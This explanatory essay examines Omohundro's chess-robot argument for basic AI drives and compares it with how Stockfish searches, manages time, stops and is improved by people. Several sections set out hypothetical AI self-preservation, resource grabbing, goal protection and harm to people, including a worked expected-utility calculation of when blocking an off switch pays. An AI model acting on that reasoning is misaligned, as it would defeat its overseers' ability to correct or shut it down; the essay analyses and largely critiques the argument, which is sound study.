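# The chess-playing robot in the basic AI drives argument, compared with real chess engines

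## The claim about the chess robot and the puzzle it raises

The chess-playing robot is a thought experiment about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used it to argue that a machine with a harmless purpose can still do a great deal of harm. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with the question "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, such a robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, he argued, because they come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". Real chess programs now play far better than any human, and there is no record of one doing any of these things.

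Omohundro took a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, worked on machine learning and vision at the University of Illinois, and later started Self-Aware Systems, a Palo Alto company that studied self-improving AI. He presented the paper at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. (Artificial general intelligence means a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a chess program handles one.) According to a transcript of the lecture, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might be wishing for a talk about chess machines. Omohundro opened his own talk by responding that even chess robots could do harm, and that one built carelessly would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. Arkin's remark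 probably didn't inspire the example, since Omohundro had already posted the paper on his website in November 2007.

Omohundro picked chess because the goal of playing it well is "simple to understand and seems harmless", as he explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he added that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal. A military robot worries people because it carries a weapon and somebody built it to hurt people. Neither reason applies to a chess robot, so if it is dangerous anyway, the danger has to come from how it pursues its goal.

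### Goals, utilities and drives

Omohundro's argument borrows most of its vocabulary from economics, and chess is a convenient place to learn it.

In the talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. A *goal* here is whatever outcome the system's choices aim at. The definition doesn't mention feelings, consciousness or how the system is built. Omohundro said he did not care whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The phrase "in the world" will be important later.

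A goal alone is not enough to make most decisions, because outcomes come in degrees and goals compete. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing machine whose owners also want it to play checkers. At any moment the machine has to decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. Economists handle this with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the system's own standard. Tournament chess already has one, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

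A player rarely knows which outcome a move will lead to. The *expected utility* of a move is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(move) = Σ P(outcome, given the move) × U(outcome)

Suppose a sharp sacrifice wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, while a quiet move wins 30%, draws 50% and loses 20%. With the tournament scoring, the sacrifice is worth 0.60 and the quiet move 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a player that maximizes expected utility sacrifices. Now suppose the player leads the tournament and a draw is nearly as good as a win, say 0.9. The sacrifice is still worth 0.60, but the quiet move is now worth 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. The player therefore chooses the quiet move, even though only its utility function has changed and the position and probabilities are the same.

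Chess players also pursue many things that earn no points in themselves. They promote a pawn to a queen, for example, because a queen helps to deliver checkmate. Promotion is an *instrumental subgoal*, something a system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper on how to build robots that accept shutdown, uses this idea to explain Omohundro's point about survival. A robot may have no preference between life and death, other things being equal, and still have to avoid death if it would prevent the robot from achieving its goal.

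In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future scores very low. Preventing the unplugging then becomes an instrumental subgoal, like promoting the pawn. Getting money and computing power becomes a subgoal too, since the robot could use them for chess books, tutors and deeper calculation.

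Omohundro calls a tendency of this sort a *drive*, meaning that it will be present in a goal-seeking system unless something counteracts it. The everyday meaning of the word is slightly misleading, because a person who files a tax return every year has a drive to do so in Omohundro's sense but probably feels no urge to. A designer can take steps to cancel a drive, which is why the 2008 claim is limited to robots built without special precautions. Besides self-protection and the acquisition of resources, Omohundro listed a system's drives to improve its own algorithms, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. The last of these would lead the robot to object to the checkers proposal, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

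The wider thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental subgoals. In chess, for example, a player who must win and a player who would be happy with a draw will both usually tuck the king away behind a row of pawns. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why a machine might work against human oversight, quotes the standard definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Bostrom, some instrumental values raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro mentions exceptions such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which gives a machine no reason to guard its power supply, though he thinks such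 goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

### What real chess programs do

A *chess engine* is a computer program that receives a chess position and returns a move, or a list of moves ranked by strength. It usually has no board, arm or screen of its own; another program shows the position to the user and passes moves between the user and the engine. Stockfish, the best-known engine, finds its move by *search*, which means trying sequences of moves inside the program and comparing the resulting positions. Omohundro's *robot*, by contrast, is a hypothetical machine that pursues a chess goal by acting in the physical world.

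Stockfish 1.0 appeared in November 2008, eight months after the Memphis conference, according to the project's own history. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, an October 2026 paper on putting engine choices into words, describes modern engines as "vastly superior to human players" and notes that Stockfish 18 evaluates millions of positions per second. Version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 in the Stockfish team's tests.

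Those points are on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. Stockfish is rated about 3650 on one list of chess engines. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen at his peak would score a little over one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. This is only a rough estimate, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

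Chess engines have a simple goal, or something very like one, and pursue it better than any person alive, so they should be the best available examples of Omohundro's robot. Yet they don't try to avoid being closed, and they don't break into other computers for extra processing power, although it would help them play better chess. Stockfish 19 even shuts itself down when it receives an invalid position.

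Stockfish has ended up with much of what the robot was supposed to seize, but people provide all of it. Many people download copies to their computers, volunteers respond to the project's requests for hours or days of processor time to help with development, and programmers keep improving its algorithms. All of this helps Stockfish win chess games.

The obvious defence is that Omohundro was never talking about programs like this. The abstract of the 2008 paper confines the drives to "sufficiently advanced" systems, and in the talk he spoke of systems that are "sufficiently powerful". That may well be right, but it needs a measure of advancement other than strength at the task. Otherwise, Stockfish should have stronger drives than almost any other machine. In the talk, Omohundro says that his reasoning about self-modification applies so long as a system has some ability to model the future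 effects of its actions. A chess engine does this many moves deep if the actions are chess moves and the effects are chess positions, so the condition is useful only if it specifies which actions and effects count.

### A claim still in use

Despite this, writers have kept using the example. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), wrote that an agent that only wants to win chess games may dismantle the world for material to enlarge its "chess brain". Clark quotes the 2008 paper's opening in full as a summary of its argument, and adds that the standard AI textbook now includes a version of the example, in which a chess machine blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power. The textbook describes such behaviour as a logical consequence of making winning the machine's only objective.

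Chin's August 2026 paper, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, brings the claim closest to real engines. Chin writes that a computer chess player whose only purpose is to win the game would still have reason not to want to be turned off during it. This claim is milder than the original in two ways. Chin says only that the player would have a reason, whereas Omohundro predicted behaviour, and Chin's claim covers a single game, whereas the robot of 2013 cared about every game it might ever win. Chin's claim is also easier to check, because computer chess players exist and people turn them off in the middle of games all the time. However, Chin confuses matters by describing Omohundro's example as a chess-playing computer program. If the 2008 prediction is read as a statement about chess programs in general, it is false.

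The opposite reading also has a problem. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, published a blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), which took Omohundro to be warning about simple chess algorithms and called this a major mistake. Its main point was that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, the game of chess, and that no amount of computing power lets the program pursue that goal outside it. But the post conceded that if somebody gave a chess-playing system strategies that reach beyond the game, "we can expect it to find" the tactics Omohundro described. If somebody taught chess to a military drone able to identify and kill combatants, the post says, no one should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

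That exchange raises two questions that need different evidence. One is what the engine lacks. The candidates are an *action set* (the options a system chooses from) that includes actions beyond the board, a *world model* (whatever the system uses to predict the results of its actions) that includes the machine itself, and an objective with a longer *horizon*, so that outcomes after the present game count. Anyone can look for these in Stockfish, whose source code is public.

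The other question is whether a machine that had all of them would behave as Omohundro predicted. The Utrecht post grants almost in passing that it would, but this is not obvious. Clark, who is sympathetic to the argument, distinguishes an incentive from a prediction of behavior. Showing that a machine would lose something by being shut down does not show that the loss is large enough to decide what the machine does. If no action that would weaken human control is worth taking, Clark says, the machine has only "a regret". Clark also reports a result by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that we should give no better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires will make choices that promote its own survival.

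Stockfish can't settle this second question, because it has no way to touch its off switch and the question is what a program would do if it could. The evidence has to come from machines that can act outside the board. Of these, researchers have studied language-model agents the most. To make one, someone gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a computer's command line, and leaves it to work over many steps.

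## How the argument gets from winning games to resisting shutdown

In the 2016 version of Omohundro's argument about the off switch, a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this and explain it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

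The nephew has a point, because the sentence is hard to argue with. It is also very compressed, and the steps it skips are the ones that matter for a comparison with chess engines. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The robot has a goal, which is to play or win chess.
2. It pursues this goal by acting in the world.
3. Before it acts, it predicts the consequences of the actions open to it.
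4. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.
5. If the robot is off, it plays no more chess.
6. Therefore, the robot acts to stay on.

Survival first comes up in the fifth line of the argument, and only as a fact about chess, so the robot doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation or any feelings about being off.

### Why the robot would maximize anything

Omohundro's defence of premise 4 comes from economics. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and other people can offer them bets that they will accept and are certain to lose. An agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximizing expected utility is open to some loss of this sort, according to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann. Omohundro concluded that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would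 try to remove all such weaknesses, including those that nobody has exploited yet, and would end up close to the rational agent of economics textbooks.

That last step is shakier than the theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, pointed out that people are inconsistent and lose money on extended warranties, but generally don't keep losing it to the same blatant trick. A machine about as hard to exploit as a person would be under little pressure to become fully consistent. It might even judge the change too dangerous, since a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, and the machine could permanently lose something it values.

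These are strong objections to the claim that every advanced AI will turn itself into a maximizer. They are much weaker against the chess robot, because its designers could build it as a maximizer from the start, and programs that score their options and take the best one are ordinary.

### What comes in with the definitions

Omohundro barely defends premises 2 and 3 because they are already part of his definition of an intelligent system, which refers to "actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish that goal". A machine that meets this definition can affect its surroundings and has some way of judging which effects would help. Omohundro therefore doesn't have to argue that the chess robot can act beyond the board. If "the world" means more than the chessboard, a machine that couldn't do so would not be intelligent in this sense, however well it played.

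Omohundro applied his conclusion to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". He included all the systems that speakers had discussed at the conference, assuming that they would keep learning and improving themselves. The first kind of action he named for such systems was changing their own software or hardware, so "sufficiently powerful" refers at least partly to a system's ability to modify itself. Stockfish could gain another thousand Elo points without becoming more powerful in that sense.

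The plural in premise 5 also matters. In the talk, a robot that is switched off "plays no more games of chess", which is a loss only if its goal covers games after the current one.

Responsible Intelligent Systems accused defenders of the argument of begging the question when they give a chess program strategies from outside chess. This seems half right. A definition can't show that any machine satisfies it, so Omohundro's definition isn't evidence about the programs people actually run. But the argument still applies to a machine that does satisfy it. Omohundro claims that such a robot, given an arm to move the pieces, will guard its plug even if nobody asked it to.

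### When blocking the switch pays

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the loss from a shutdown may be too small to be worth preventing.

Suppose the robot plays 10 games a day, wins 90% of them, and counts each win as 1. Its owner will switch it off for good tonight with probability 0.5. If it stays on, it will play for another 100 days. The robot could ensure it stays on by locking the door to the room with the switch, but this would take the time of one of today's games.

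| Choice | Expected wins today | Chance of staying on | Expected wins later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 9 | 0.5 | 450 | 459 |
| Block the switch | 8.1 | 1 | 900 | 908.1 |

A robot that maximizes expected wins locks the door. To state the rule in general, let V be the value of staying on, q the amount by which the robot predicts that blocking will cut the chance of shutdown, and c the cost of blocking. Blocking adds q × V to the robot's expected utility and takes away c, so it pays when

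q × V > c

In the example, q × V is 0.5 × 900 = 450 and c is 0.9, so the exact figures hardly matter. With c at 0.9, blocking is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of shutdown by more than 0.001. It would still be worthwhile if keeping the owner away from the switch took 49 of the 100 days.

The cost c includes only what the robot's utility function counts. In the 2013 text, Omohundro imagined a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the machine. The robot then acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". In the example above, injuring the owner adds only the lost playing time to c.

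Designers could discourage the robot from injuring its owner by making the utility function subtract 1,000 wins for an injury. A plan that injured the owner would then lose at least 1,000 and gain only 450. The robot would drop that plan, but it would still lock the door, since that hurts nobody.

Omohundro doubted that adding penalties one at a time would work. In a 2012 magazine article, which he posted on the Self-Aware Systems website, he considered a chess robot that robs people at cash machines to pay for chess books and computer time. If its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, it might stand ten feet away and rob people there. If they give it the value that taking things by force is wrong, it might hire someone else to do it. Each penalty makes one plan less attractive, so the robot switches to the next best one. He proposed building in compassion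 and altruism from the beginning, because a robot that already had its chess goal would resist having them added later.

Under the same rule, the robot should sometimes leave the switch alone. An owner who was only thinking about a shutdown may well go through with it after finding the door locked, which makes q negative. V can be negative too. Clark, who likewise treats the threat of human intervention as a probability times a loss, notes that a machine could place a positive value on intervention if it expected people to catch errors it would otherwise make.

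Suppose the owner wants to switch the robot off for one day to fix a bug, after which it will win 95% of its games. Over the 100 days, the robot can expect 99 × 9.5 = 940.5 wins with the repair and 900 without it. A robot that aims to win as many games as possible should therefore allow the shutdown. Premise 5 holds only for a lasting shutdown, or at least one that reduces the robot's expected wins.

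### Which chess goal?

The example used wins as its unit, but Omohundro has worded the robot's goal in several ways, and V depends heavily on the wording.

Omohundro's 2008 talk doesn't specify the robot's exact utility function. The robot misses games when it is off, so the natural reading is that it values playing them. If it counted games regardless of the result, V would be 1,000 in the example, and the robot would have no reason to play well. It could lose quickly and start another. Omohundro presumably didn't mean this, since elsewhere in the talk he mentioned an internal register that counts the robot's wins.

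Omohundro brought up the register to warn about a different mistake. A robot told to make the number in the register as large as possible can increase it directly, without playing chess. He compared this to rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains, which stopped eating and pressed a lever all day. His remedy was to define the utility function in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world. This may well be good advice, but the robot then needs a model of the world to know how it is doing, whereas with the register it needed only a number in memory.

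By 2013 the robot's goal was to win as many games as possible against good players. This is the most precise of the three versions and makes the strongest case for resisting shutdown, because every extra day of play adds to the total. Since only wins against good players count, the robot can't run up its score against beginners. It also has a reason to keep some good players around, which Omohundro doesn't discuss. If it killed them all, it would have nobody left to beat, although other machines might do as opponents.

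The 2016 goal, to "play good chess", is different because it concerns the quality of play. Suppose the robot's goal is to have the highest possible percentage of wins, and it has won 90% of its games so far. That figure will be about 90% whether the owner switches the robot off tonight or lets it play for another 100 days at the same standard. V is therefore roughly zero, and the robot has nothing to gain by locking the door.

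Omohundro's one-sentence arguments from that year switch between the two readings. He argues that resources and better algorithms would help the robot play *better* chess, that copies would mean *more* chess, and that changing its goal would mean *less*. The argument about the off switch belongs with the last two, because being off reduces how much chess the robot plays, not how well it plays. This doesn't refute Omohundro, who can say that he meant plenty of good chess. But the shutdown argument works only if the robot's goal, which he chose because it seemed simple and harmless, includes a preference for more games.

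The 2016 version is also more cautious, because it describes only what "you should" do if you have the goal, whereas in 2008 and 2013 Omohundro described what the robot *will* do. Premises 3 and 4 turn the "should" claim into a "will" claim.

### Hibbard's machine

A goal about the quality of play isn't necessarily safe. In Hibbard's fuller account, a machine with the goal of playing chess as well as possible dismantles the world to build a bigger "chess brain", using human infrastructure and even human bodies as raw material for new circuits. More circuits allow deeper calculation and therefore better moves, and the machine's instructions contain no social norms that would make using human bodies worse than using any other matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* thus reaches a worse outcome than the 2008 paper's opening without relying on the number of games.

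In Hibbard's second scenario, the machine faces a rival that might beat it and decides to smash the rival. This fits the stated goal less well, because smashing an opponent prevents a loss but doesn't improve anyone's chess. Like Omohundro, Hibbard seems to have changed the goal from playing well to winning without noticing.

Hibbard objected to the word "drive" and preferred to speak of unintended instrumental *actions*. His term helps in the comparison with chess engines because it raises the question of whether the machine can perform the action, while "drive" suggests something a machine could have without any means of acting on it. Hibbard also said explicitly that the danger depends on what the machine knows. He gave Google's self-driving car of 2014 as a contrast. Human designers had mostly laid out its model of the streets, and that model could not express an action that threatened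 humanity. He was worried about machines that would learn their own models, in more detail than any person could check.

### Resources, copies, goals and self-improvement

Omohundro derived the other drives in the same way, by comparing what the robot gains from an action with what it loses. In the chess example, these drives differ greatly in strength.

If extra computing power raised the robot's win rate from 90% to 92%, it would win 20 more of its remaining 1,000 games. Winning every game would add only 100. So a robot that already wins most of its games has a limited amount to gain from more computing power, or from money spent on playing better. Omohundro claims that systems in general prefer to get resources early, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. He thought this would eventually drive them into space, where most of the resources are. But 100 days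 of chess would not justify a space programme. The robot would need a much longer future, or a goal with more room for improvement.

If the robot's goal counts its copies' wins as its own, and there are enough good opponents, each copy that plays for the 100 days adds another 900 wins. Under the 2013 goal, copying therefore adds at least nine times as many wins as any possible improvement in play. If the goal counts only the original's wins, a copy is valuable only to the extent that it helps the original, for instance by guarding the plug. Omohundro wrote that the value of copying depends on exactly how the goal is formulated.

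The more copies of itself the robot makes, the less it matters if somebody switches one off, which seems to weaken the argument that it would resist shutdown. Omohundro's answer was that each copy would still usually protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The robot protects its goal because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. "The Basic AI Drives" illustrates this with a book-loving machine that somebody persuades to burn books. The machine would be content to burn them after the change, but it decides before the change, when it still loves books and would see the result as a disaster.

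Omohundro allowed for exceptions, though. For example, a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse. Suppose the owner offers the robot a choice between permanent shutdown and a new goal under which it spends half its time on checkers. Shutdown would give it no more chess wins, and the mixed schedule would give it about 450, so by its present standard it should accept the new goal. Omohundro mentioned defeated military systems that would accept a similar deal.

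The case for self-improvement is that the robot has to develop a better algorithm only once to benefit from it in every later game. Omohundro expected this incentive to be so strong that a machine would work around barriers put in its way. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. Omohundro's talk already contains one reason for doubt. A modification that accidentally alters the robot's goal, even slightly, could make it act badly, from its current point of view, in all its future games. In the example, a rewrite with a 1% chance of turning the robot into a checkers player loses 9 expected wins, so an improvement that adds fewer than 9 isn't worth making. Omohundro took this risk as a reason for the robot to study itself carefully before changing anything. If careful study is difficult or takes a lot of resources,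 the risk could just as well be a reason for the robot to leave its code alone.

### Three assumptions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. *AI prediction case study 5* considers the weak claim nearly certain but finds that the strong one needs further assumptions. One is that the drives would be strong enough for the machine to sacrifice anything else to its goal. Many people, by contrast, turn down high-powered careers and make no effort to become more rational.

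The rule q × V > c shows which further assumptions the off-switch argument needs. The robot must have the option to block the switch, which in the example it could do by locking a door. If it could only make chess moves, the table would have no second row.

The robot's world model must also include the switch and the fact that pressing it ends the chess. This is a separate requirement because q is the reduction in the chance of shutdown that the robot *predicts*. If its model covers only the board and the pieces, even a robot with a strong arm standing right next to the door will predict that no arm movement affects whether it stays on. Its q is then zero for every action, including those that would have worked.

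Finally, V must be large compared with what the robot loses by blocking the switch. In the example, V was large because the robot had 100 more days of play and a goal that counted every win in them. If the goal covered only the game in progress, V could never exceed one win, and doing anything about the switch would be worthwhile only if it improved the robot's chance of winning that game.

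## How Stockfish chooses a move and what happens when it is stopped

The chess robot resists being unplugged because it compares futures in which it is switched off with futures in which it keeps running. Stockfish also compares futures, and does so very quickly. Anyone can trace a single request through its source code to see where, if anywhere, a shutdown could be part of that comparison.

### From a position to a move

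Suppose somebody plays White against Stockfish and opens by moving the king's pawn two squares. The program that draws the board (the graphical user interface, or GUI) sends Stockfish the position and a command to start calculating. Stockfish sets up the position on an internal board and lists the 20 legal moves it can choose from as Black.

Each of these moves leads to a new position in which White has about 30 moves, each of those leads to another position, and so on. *Minmax with Alpha Beta Pruning* (2026), a short introduction for programmers, calls this branching structure the game tree. The tree is too large to search completely, so the program stops searching at some depth and estimates which side is better.

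In Stockfish the estimate comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with many values that are adjusted by training. The developers removed the last of their hand-written evaluation rules in Stockfish 16.1. For version 19 they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a network built for another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The resulting network is small enough to score a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Part of the speed comes from updating the previous calculation after each move instead of starting again, which works because a move changes only a few squares. When developers switched off this updating in a 2023 version, the search slowed by 46% and the engine lost about 68 Elo points, according to *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's measurements.

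Chess players used to read an engine's score as a count of pawns. Today a score of +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning. The conversion in Stockfish's 2025 source code is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

where v is the raw score and a and b depend on how many pieces are left. In a typical middlegame, a is about 377 and b about 71. A raw score of 0 then gives each side a 0.5% chance of winning and leaves 99% for a draw. Half a pawn gives White only about 6.5%, but a full pawn gives 50%, with nearly all the rest draws. In tournament points, +1.00 is therefore worth about 0.75. These figures describe Stockfish playing against itself, and a human opponent would lose from most of these positions.

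### A two-move tree

The rule for combining the scores is *minimax*. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will choose the reply that makes it lowest. Suppose White can make a quiet knight move (A) or take a pawn with the queen (B), and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A: quiet knight move | A1 | +0.6 |
| A: quiet knight move | A2 | +0.2 |
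| A: quiet knight move | A3 | +0.9 |
| B: queen takes pawn | B1: Black takes the queen | −8.0 |
| B: queen takes pawn | B2 | not examined |
| B: queen takes pawn | B3 | not examined |

Black's best answer to A is A2, so A is worth +0.2. The search then turns to B and finds that Black can take the queen, so B is worth at most −8.0. White will prefer A whether B2 and B3 are better or worse for Black than taking the queen, so the search skips both replies.

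Programmers call this a cut-off, and they call minimax with cut-offs *alpha-beta search*. Alpha is the score that White can already count on, here +0.2, and beta is the equivalent for Black. The cut-off skips two of the six evaluations without changing White's choice. How many evaluations are skipped depends on the order in which the moves are searched. A search that started with B would have had to score all six positions, because a guaranteed −8.0 would not rule out anything in A.

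Stockfish therefore tries to look at good moves first, and *iterative deepening* helps it do so. It searches to a depth of one half-move (a move by one player), then starts again and searches to two, then three, each time beginning with the best move from the previous round. Repeating the earlier searches wastes relatively little effort, since each round is usually bigger than the last. Starting shallow also gives Stockfish a usable answer almost immediately.

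Plain minimax would get stuck at a depth of eight or perhaps ten half-moves, according to the Stockfish project. To search deeper, Stockfish skips moves that merely look bad and searches other doubtful ones less deeply, which eliminates over 90% of the moves. Stockfish 18 reached depth 20 from the starting position after looking at 782,174 positions, whereas a full tree of that depth, with 30 moves at every turn, would end in about 3.5 × 10²⁹ positions. As a result of skipping so much, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

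Stockfish searches some critical moves, such as checks, more deeply than the rest. It also tries not to stop searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces. In the example, a search that ended just after the queen took the pawn would score B as winning a free pawn.

When the search ends, Stockfish sends the GUI a line of text with the best move it has found, and then it waits.

### What "go", "stop" and "quit" do

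The lines of text follow the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) protocol. Shredder Chess' *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) requires an engine to wait for the command "go" before it starts calculating, even while its opponent is thinking. The GUI can add limits to the command, such as the time left on each clock, a maximum depth or a number of positions. With "go infinite", the engine must keep calculating until somebody stops it.

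"Stop" means the engine should end its calculation as soon as possible and send the best move it has found. "Quit" means the program itself should end as soon as possible. An engine must be able to read these commands while it is calculating, so the protocol effectively requires an off switch that works at all times. The GUI also kills an engine that fails to identify itself within a certain time after starting up.

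In Stockfish's 2025 source code, a single line handles both "stop" and "quit" by halting the search. The only difference is that "quit" also ends the loop that reads commands, which ends the program. If the GUI crashes and closes the channel through which commands arrive, Stockfish acts as if it had received "quit", whereas a robot with a drive to stay on would be unlikely to switch itself off when its owner disappeared.

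The stop command sets a flag, a value in memory that every part of the search can read. The search checks this flag at nearly every position it visits. Once the flag is set, each unfinished calculation returns a placeholder number, because the function has to return something. The level above also checks the flag and discards the number because, according to a comment in Stockfish's search code, the value "cannot be trusted".

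In the two-move example, if the user sends "stop" while Stockfish is still working on B1, the program drops B unfinished and plays A, without ever comparing stopping with carrying on.

Stopping the search early can weaken Stockfish's play, because a search that ends after one second will on average find a worse move than one that runs for ten. A machine that predicted the interruption would therefore have some reason to avoid it. But Stockfish's search tree contains only chess positions, connected by chess moves. The search scores checkmate as a loss for the side that suffers it, and stalemate, repetition and the fifty-move rule as draws. It has no score for a shutdown, because no sequence of moves leads to one, so the probability of being switched off does not affect which move Stockfish chooses.

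### The clock

Time management is the part of Stockfish that most resembles concern for its own running. A player whose clock runs out usually loses, so the engine has to ration its calculation time over the whole game. At the start of each search, it works out a target time and a maximum time from the clock readings sent with the "go" command. It also reserves a little time for delays between the engine and the GUI.

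In a game with ten minutes per player, no extra time per move and a reserve of 10 milliseconds a move, the formulas in Stockfish's 2025 source code give a target of about 15.5 seconds and a maximum of about 104 seconds for White's first move. If White has ten seconds left after 50 moves each, the target falls to about half a second and the maximum to 3.6 seconds. The maximum is never more than about 83% of the time remaining.

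Stockfish adjusts the target as it searches. It takes longer if the score has been falling or the best move keeps changing. It finishes early if it has spent almost all its effort on a single move for some time, which usually means there is no serious alternative. When only one move is legal, it searches for at most half a second, for the benefit of people watching.

From the outside, Stockfish's time management can look like the behaviour Omohundro predicted. Stockfish needs time in order to win, and it avoids running out. Saving time even resembles an instrumental subgoal, since time on the clock is worth nothing in itself.

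The programmers, however, did the reasoning behind Stockfish's time management. They knew that a player who runs out of time loses, so they wrote formulas to prevent it. The search couldn't have discovered this, because the positions in its tree have no clock. If somebody deleted the time-management code, Stockfish would keep searching until it lost on time, and no other part of the program would compensate. By contrast, a drive in Omohundro's sense should reappear in some form after being removed, as long as the machine still has its goal and can work out what serves it.

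The formulas also make Stockfish stop searching. When the time for a move is up, Stockfish sets the same flag that the user's "stop" command sets, and in an ordinary timed game this happens on nearly every move. The budget covers only the game clock, so if the user sends "quit" with nine minutes left, the remaining time doesn't affect what the program does next.

### More time, processors and memory

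This is surprising because Stockfish gains a good deal from more resources. The project has measured the gain by having Stockfish play against itself with unequal resources.

| Advantage | Time per player | Gain in Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the thinking time | 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 218 | 73 |
| 8 threads against 1 | 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 179 | 60 |
| 8 threads against 1 | 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 327 | 109 |

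The times are for the player without the advantage. A *thread* is a line of work that a processor can run alongside others, so eight threads can use eight cores at once. The last column gives the gain per doubling, which is each gain divided by three, because a factor of eight is three doublings. In the first match, the side with more time won 561 of 1,000 games and lost 5.

Those matches are several versions old, but extra time still helps. Stockfish 17.1 gained 29 points, give or take 4, from 20% more time. If that rate held up to a full doubling, the gain would be about 110 points. Stockfish 5 gained 31 points from the same advantage, so a decade of better software has barely reduced the value of extra time in these tests.

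The size of the gain depends on how people measure it. On one rating list from March 2026, Stockfish 18 is only 10 points stronger with four cores than with two, because about nine in ten games on that list are draws and a slightly stronger engine has few chances to win. Testers measure larger differences by starting games from positions where one side already has an advantage.

Memory matters less. Stockfish uses it for the *hash table*, which stores the results for positions it has already searched, so that it doesn't have to search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. In games of four minutes per player, cutting the table from 256 megabytes to 1 megabyte lowered version 15.1's rating by about 95 points, but cutting it to 64 megabytes made no measurable difference.

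Stockfish could therefore play better chess by using more of the computer it runs on, and Omohundro expected a machine in this situation to take more resources on its own. The user controls how much Stockfish gets through two settings, Threads and Hash, which fix the number of threads and the size of the hash table. Stockfish applies changes to them only after the current search has finished. By default it uses one thread and 16 megabytes. On a computer with eight cores, it leaves seven unused unless someone changes the Threads setting, and plays well over a hundred rating points below its potential in fast games.

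Stockfish's developers advise users to give the engine all but one or two of the available threads, leaving the rest for other tasks. Version 17.1 removed an old limit of 1,024 threads, so Stockfish can now use as many as the user's system can handle. If the operating system mistakenly runs the engine on slower cores, the developers advise the user to raise Stockfish's priority in the task manager, possibly every time the program starts, whereas a resource-seeking engine would presumably raise its own priority.

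### Who improves Stockfish

Better algorithms increase playing strength even more than extra threads do. At ten seconds per game, Stockfish 17 is about as strong as Stockfish 14 with a full minute. In longer games, version 14 would need about 16 times as much time to match version 17. If a chess engine had a drive to improve itself, it could gain a lot of playing strength.

People make the improvements to Stockfish. A developer who has an idea for a better search writes the change and submits it to Fishtest, the project's public testing network, where volunteers' computers play games between the changed version and the current one. Stockfish's developers require this test for every change that affects how the search behaves, and they usually test new neural networks against the current one in the same way.

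Most changes make a tiny difference, so it takes many games to tell whether they help. A change that makes the program 1% faster adds about 1.4 Elo points in one-minute games and has nearly an 85% chance of passing the longer of the two standard tests. Fishtest can use tens of thousands of processor cores at once, according to the announcement of Stockfish 16. By June 2026, it had played over 10 billion games and used more than 20,200 years of processor time, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*.

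In a change to Stockfish from August 2026, a developer used a different method to train a new network, and found that it was slightly slower than the old one but evaluated positions more accurately. According to the developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of speed in very long games. Stockfish played the test games, but it didn't propose, train or decide to adopt the network.

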